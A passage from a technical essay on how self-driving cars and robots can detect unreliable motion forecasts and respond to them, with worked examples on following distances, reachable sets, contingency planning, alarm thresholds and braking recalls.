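| Correlation between predicted and true slides | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Self-disagreement | 0.159 | 0.153 |
| Anchored disagreement | 0.195 | 0.299 |
| Correlation of self-disagreement with error | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of anchored disagreement with error | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Self-disagreement was about the same whether or not the model had the right evidence. Anchored disagreement was lower for 73% of the objects when the model had the right evidence, and it closely followed the size of the error in both conditions.

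These high correlations are not very surprising, because IMPLY uses the same simulator that produced the true slides and can therefore infer a lot about the right answer from two observed pushes. A system with such a good simulator could fit the mass and friction and forecast the slide without a world model. The method would be more valuable if it also worked with a rough simulator, which Mehta and Baviskar haven't tested. They also note that the method requires the object to have been pushed before. The equivalent for a truck would be to compare the model's braking forecasts with a stop the system has already seen, and on many roads it won't have seen one.

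### Warnings before anything goes wrong

Some cues can warn a system before the road user does anything unexpected, and so before there is a residual. A tow hook under a parked car means the car may move with nobody in it. A siren means a vehicle may not stop at a red light. To use such a cue, the system has to detect it, connect it to the right object, and have been programmed or trained to recognize what it implies.

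Cues are especially valuable because unusual behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 vehicles will behave unlike their class. A residual test that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 95 unusual vehicles and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Now suppose a cue such as a tow hook is present on 80 of the unusual vehicles and 100 of the ordinary ones. If the system flagged every vehicle with the cue, it would be right 44% of the time. If it flagged only those that the residual test also caught, and the two made mistakes independently, it would be right 94% of the time. A system could therefore rely less on the class-based prediction when it detects the cue, and use a lower threshold for residuals from then on.

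The hidden front section of the Cruise bus is a different kind of cue because it concerns the system's own evidence. The software could have detected that its view was blocked before the bus slowed down. If a hidden front section might be braking at 2 m/s², a forecast that assumes constant speed could be wrong about its position by 1 metre after one second and 4 metres after two. A system can track how long ago it last measured each thing a forecast depends on, and increase its uncertainty as that time grows.

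The system can also keep track of what it has never observed, such as a particular truck braking. It has never seen most trucks brake, so a missing observation can't justify an alarm each time, but the system can use these gaps to identify which forecasts are based only on the class.

General features of the scene are less useful. Guo and Su found in 2025 that the number of road users, their speeds and the view of the map hardly changed when a predictor switched between its low-error and high-error modes. A useful cue probably has to relate specifically to how the object will move.

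Even a specific cue can mislead, like the angle of the car that seemed about to back into a parking space. The absence of a cue can also mislead, as it seems to have done in Fail2Drive when an ordinary car took the right of way. A system that relies only on cues such as sirens and tow hooks would be unprepared for a driver who runs a red light in an ordinary car, so it would also need to check its forecasts against what the driver does.

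## What should a system do after it flags a prediction?

A vehicle can't stop planning because one of its forecasts is unreliable. It can respond in several ways, and each one replaces the class-based prediction with a different assumption:

| Response | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the forecast | The true future is close to the predicted ones | The forecast is centred on the wrong behaviour |
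| Use a simpler motion model | The present motion will continue | The road user brakes, turns or sets off |
| Avoid every position the road user could reach | The limits on its acceleration and steering are right | The limits are wrong, or the positions fill the road |
| Keep a plan that works under several forecasts | One of the forecasts is right | All the forecasts share an error |
| Gather more evidence | There is time to wait | The evidence comes only with the emergency |
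| Slow down | Traffic behind can slow down too | Someone is following closely |
| Hand over to a person | The person has time to understand the scene | The danger is seconds away |

### A following-distance example

Take the car from the braking example, whose class brakes at 3 m/s² on average but which has averaged 6 over four stops. A robotaxi is following it, and both are travelling at 15 metres per second. The robotaxi takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at least that hard, the robotaxi needs a gap of

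gap = vt + v²/(2a) − v²/(2b)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the robotaxi's braking and b the braking of the car ahead. The first two terms add up to 45 metres, so the gap depends on what the planner assumes about b:

| Assumption about the car ahead | Braking (m/s²) | Gap needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Class forecast | 3 | 7.5 |
| Estimate from its four stops (τ = 1) | 5.4 | 24 |
| Limit that covers 97.5% of its next stops | 7.5 | 30 |
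| Worst case on a dry road | 8 | 31 |

The worst-case bound requires about 23 metres of extra space. If the two vehicles kept the 7.5-metre gap instead, they would have to slow from 15 to 6.4 metres per second to be equally safe. Learning about this particular car reduces the extra space surprisingly little. Four stops give a fairly good estimate of its average braking, but if σ represents real variation between stops, the next stop could be much harder than average.

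The robotaxi could also follow more closely if it braked harder. At 6 m/s², it would need a gap of only 12 metres in the worst case. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) discusses this choice for a planner that always keeps a verified emergency manoeuvre in reserve. If the planner brakes gently, it takes longer to reach a safe state, so it has to look further ahead and becomes more cautious. The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise, which would require 22 metres in this example.

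### Wider forecasts and simpler ones

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) starts with a predictor that gives a normal distribution over a person's next actions, and increases the variance when confidence in the predictor falls. This works best when the forecast is roughly right. If a model predicts braking of 3 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation has to grow 7.5-fold to put 6 m/s² within two standard deviations of the mean. The wider forecast also includes a car that doesn't brake at all, so the planner has to allow for behaviour that the car's record makes very unlikely.

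A simpler model can be more accurate than a widened one. In their survey of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues describe APE, a system in which a network chooses between a learned forecast and constant velocity. This significantly improved forecasts on datasets it hadn't trained on. However, the network learned from its original dataset when to switch, so it may choose badly when a road user is unlike anyone in that data. Constant velocity would have suited the pickup towed backwards in Phoenix, and it beat the learned predictors on average in the simulated encounters with emergency vehicles. But it can't predict that a driver is about to brake.

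### Every position a vehicle could reach

A reachable set contains every state that a road user could get to in a given time, within limits on its acceleration and steering. A planner that avoids the whole set doesn't need to predict what the road user intends. But the set grows quickly. If a car can speed up or slow down by 3 m/s², its position is uncertain by 1.5 metres in either direction after one second and by 24 metres after four. *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) therefore uses reachable sets only for the near future and sampled forecasts after that.

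The limits can bring back the class assumption that the planner was meant to avoid. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) assumes that other vehicles obey traffic rules when it calculates their worst-case motion. That calculation would probably not cover a fire engine in the oncoming lane, like the one that collided with a Cruise car.

*Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) also allows for errors in the model of how a vehicle moves. The vehicle's response to acceleration and steering can differ from the model by 10% and 18% respectively. To save time, the method calculates only how far the vehicle could move in one direction, such as towards the robot. This took 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.46 seconds for the full set of positions it could reach, but the distances were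 up to 4.8% shorter. A planner would need to add a margin for that shortfall. A 10% allowance would also not cover a truck with half the usual braking.

### Keeping several plans open

A contingency planner prepares a separate plan for each of several forecasts, but starts them all with the same actions. The car carries out these actions while it observes which forecast is coming true. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 100 simulated merges. A planner that used only the most likely forecast collided in 6 of them. One that looked for a single plan to suit the four most likely forecasts had no collisions, but abandoned 13 merges. The paper's contingency planner, with two branches, had no collisions and abandoned 4.

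A system can also lose options while it waits for evidence. In one junction scene, the planner estimated that it needed 1.7 seconds to tell the forecasts apart, but it could keep both plans open for only 0.9 seconds. It therefore replaced the faster plan with a more cautious one that left time to wait. Extra branches would not help if every forecast made the same mistake, such as predicting that the towed pickup would swing back into line.

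Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared several of these responses in one highway scene. A car changes lanes, pauses, and then suddenly moves across in front of the automated car. Each planner drove the scene 33 times, with different starting distances:

| Planner | Collisions | Average speed (m/s) | Smallest distance (m) |
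|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted path only | 27% | 19.9 | 0.31 |
| Constant velocity | 18% | 20.2 | 0.35 |
| Worst-case reachable sets | 0% | 15.8 | 6.53 |
| Learned reachable sets, single plan | 0% | 14.3 | 5.61 |
| Learned reachable sets, contingency plan | 0% | 19.3 | 1.48 |

The learned sets start with accelerations of only 0.2 m/s² forwards or backwards and 0.1 m/s² sideways, and expand whenever the other driver exceeds the current limits. Using these sets with a contingency plan, the planner avoided collisions at almost full speed. But this driver had already changed lanes once before the dangerous lane change, which gave the planner useful evidence. If the driver had been perfectly steady until a sudden swerve, the set would still have been very small when the swerve began, and the method guarantees safety only while drivers stay within the learned limits. The "worst case" assumed accelerations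 of at most 3 m/s², which is below the physical limit.

### Slowing down and handing over

Many systems brake when they have no better plan. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that checks each recovery plan before using it and brakes if none passes, but the braking doesn't have to pass the same check. The fallback in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down, while trying to leave it able to finish the trip.

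Braking shifts some risk to whoever is behind. Suppose a robotaxi and a motorcycle behind it are both moving at 10 m/s, and the rider takes one second to react before braking at 7 m/s². If the robotaxi also brakes at 7 m/s², the rider needs a gap of 10 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 3 m/s², 2.6 metres is enough. An early, gentle response to weak evidence is therefore much safer for the rider than a late, hard one.

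A person can help once the vehicle is no longer in immediate danger. In June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene, braked hard to a stop, and then reversed under the guidance of a remote worker. The worker had time to help because the vehicle was already stationary. If a remote worker needed five seconds to understand a scene, a car moving at 15 metres per second would travel 75 metres in that time. Even the operator in the Tempe crash, who was already in the car, took the wheel too late.

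### Zoox's braking recall

Zoox's chronology for NHTSA describes two crashes caused partly by unnecessary braking. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a Zoox test vehicle braked hard for a bicyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the vehicle from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and moved across its lane from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle.

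Both riders had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), which opened an investigation that May. The agency closed the investigation in March 2025. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions by braking hard, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injuries. Claims Journal reported that Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles, although the company had finished installing the new version the previous November. Zoox had argued that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the consequences minor.

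The San Francisco crash may have involved a class-based mistake, if the software expected a motorcycle to leave as much room as a car would, but the documents don't describe the forecast or mention a monitor that flags unreliable predictions. They are evidence that needless braking can cause harm, whatever triggers it. NHTSA did not publish how many hard stops prevented a collision, so we can't tell whether the software braked too readily overall.

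### Where to set the threshold

Uber's action suppression, which delayed emergency braking for a second, was meant to avoid this kind of false alarm. Setting a monitor's alarm threshold involves the same trade-off between delay and false alarms. Guo and Su can give guarantees for both their detector's delay and its false-alarm rate, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

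Take the earlier example of 100 unusual vehicles among 100,000. The table compares the residual test from that example, which has a low threshold, with two stricter thresholds and with having no alarm at all. The last three columns show the total cost if a missed deviation costs 20, 100 or 1,000 times as much as a needless intervention, assuming that every justified intervention works and costs nothing:

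| Threshold | Missed deviations | Needless interventions | Cost at 20 | Cost at 100 | Cost at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 95%, 5% false alarms) | 5 | 4,995 | 5,095 | 5,495 | 9,995 |
| Medium (80%, 0.5%) | 20 | 500 | 900 | 2,500 | 20,500 |
| High (50%, 0.05%) | 50 | 50 | 1,050 | 5,050 | 50,050 |
| No alarm | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

If a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the low threshold is worse than having no alarm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the low threshold is the best of the four. The right threshold therefore also depends on how the system responds to an alarm. A system could use a low threshold for slightly increasing its following distance, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and a much higher one for braking hard.

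### Does acting on an alarm help?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured what happens after an alarm in simulated robot arms. They saved the simulation's state at many points in each attempt at a task, then restarted it from those points 128,340 times in total, with different responses. The alarms concerned failing tasks rather than mispredicted objects, but the same calculation applies to any alarm.

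They derived the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and starting again still saves time:

highest rate = p/(1 − p) × (saving per failure)/(cost per false alarm)

In one set of tests, 13.7% of attempts failed, a ratio of 0.159 failures to each success. A monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress saved an average of 0.079 resets per failure, with time and resets counted in the same unit. Each false alarm wasted 1.24 resets because the robot had to abandon a good attempt and restart. The highest acceptable false alarm rate was therefore 0.159 × 0.079/1.24, or about 1%, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Even if the monitor had recognised every failure immediately, the highest acceptable rate would have been only about 3%.

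The monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons on five standard measures of detection and timing. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared costs instead, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. One type of monitor did reduce costs in some tests with weakened controllers, which failed more often. Every failure in these experiments was an attempt that ran out of time, so missing one did little harm. A self-driving car that misses a deviation may hit someone, which would justify many more false alarms.

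*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a wrong agent model. A simulated robot arm shares a table with another arm that may suddenly change its behaviour, for example from helping to blocking. Collisions after the change averaged 2.34 per episode without detection and 1.11 with it, counting any approach within 10 centimetres as a collision.

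The benefit disappeared in a second test with longer episodes. The arm had 2.4 collisions without detection and between 2.6 and 3.5 with the four detectors that received no privileged information. One detector detected 97.3% of the changes, but the arm using it spent 13.4 steps dangerously close to the other arm, compared with 5.0 steps without detection. Naik and colleagues suggest that even an arm with perfect detection came too close for a time because it switched strategy abruptly, but they don't explain why the arm did so well without detection. Its original strategy may already have been fairly safe, and some of its responses to alarms may not have been.

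The most encouraging result comes from *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), which used a monitor to trigger recovery while a real robot packed reels. The robot completed 35 of 40 trials, with no false recovery triggers. With only 40 trials, though, the true rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 7% per trial.

Small failure rates add up over long tasks. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a robot with a 98% chance of completing each of 50 stages will finish the task only 36% of the time. If the robot detects 90% of failures and recovers from 80% of those, this rises to 76%. The calculation leaves out false alarms, however. If each stage had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of tasks would have at least one. *Physical AI* recommends reporting missed failures, false stops per operating hour, and the time from a detectable deviation to the protective response.

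### What a flag should report

A planner needs more than a warning that something is unusual. It needs to know which assumption failed, how far ahead the failure matters, and which parts of the forecast it can still use. For some of the earlier examples, a flag could contain:

| Case | Failed assumption | When it matters | What remains predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed at an angle | It will swing into line behind the tow truck | Immediately | Its speed and offset, while the tow truck drives straight |
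| Car that brakes unusually hard | It will brake like an average car | From about a second after it starts braking | Its lane and direction |
| Bus with its front section hidden | The front is still moving at its last measured speed | Increasingly, from when the front disappears | The rear's motion over the next moment |
| Delivery driver of neither listed type | The driver's response doesn't depend on what the robotaxi does | The next time they meet | The van's physical limits |

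Each case calls for a different response. The planner could use a constant-velocity forecast for the pickup. It could leave a longer gap behind the hard-braking car without changing the forecast of that car's lane. It could forecast the bus's motion from the rear section, and avoid the reachable set of the delivery driver's van until it had learned more.

RESCUE provides some indirect evidence that this information would help. Sending the same alarms to a scripted recovery instead of a full reset cut the overhead by a factor of 3 to 13. But with one weakened controller, the script reduced the number of failed attempts with a recoverable moment from 51 to 41 out of 87. The best response therefore depends on what has gone wrong, which an alarm alone doesn't specify. Ajith and colleagues' monitor reports whether the robot has failed and whether it is picking up, handing over or placing the reel,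 so a controller can use both to choose a recovery.

A flag should also record when the system collected its evidence. *Physical AI* notes that measurements taken after a robot withdraws its hand may no longer describe the contact that failed. A warning that a taxi brakes hard should expire when another driver takes over or, if the system can't detect the change, after a fixed time.
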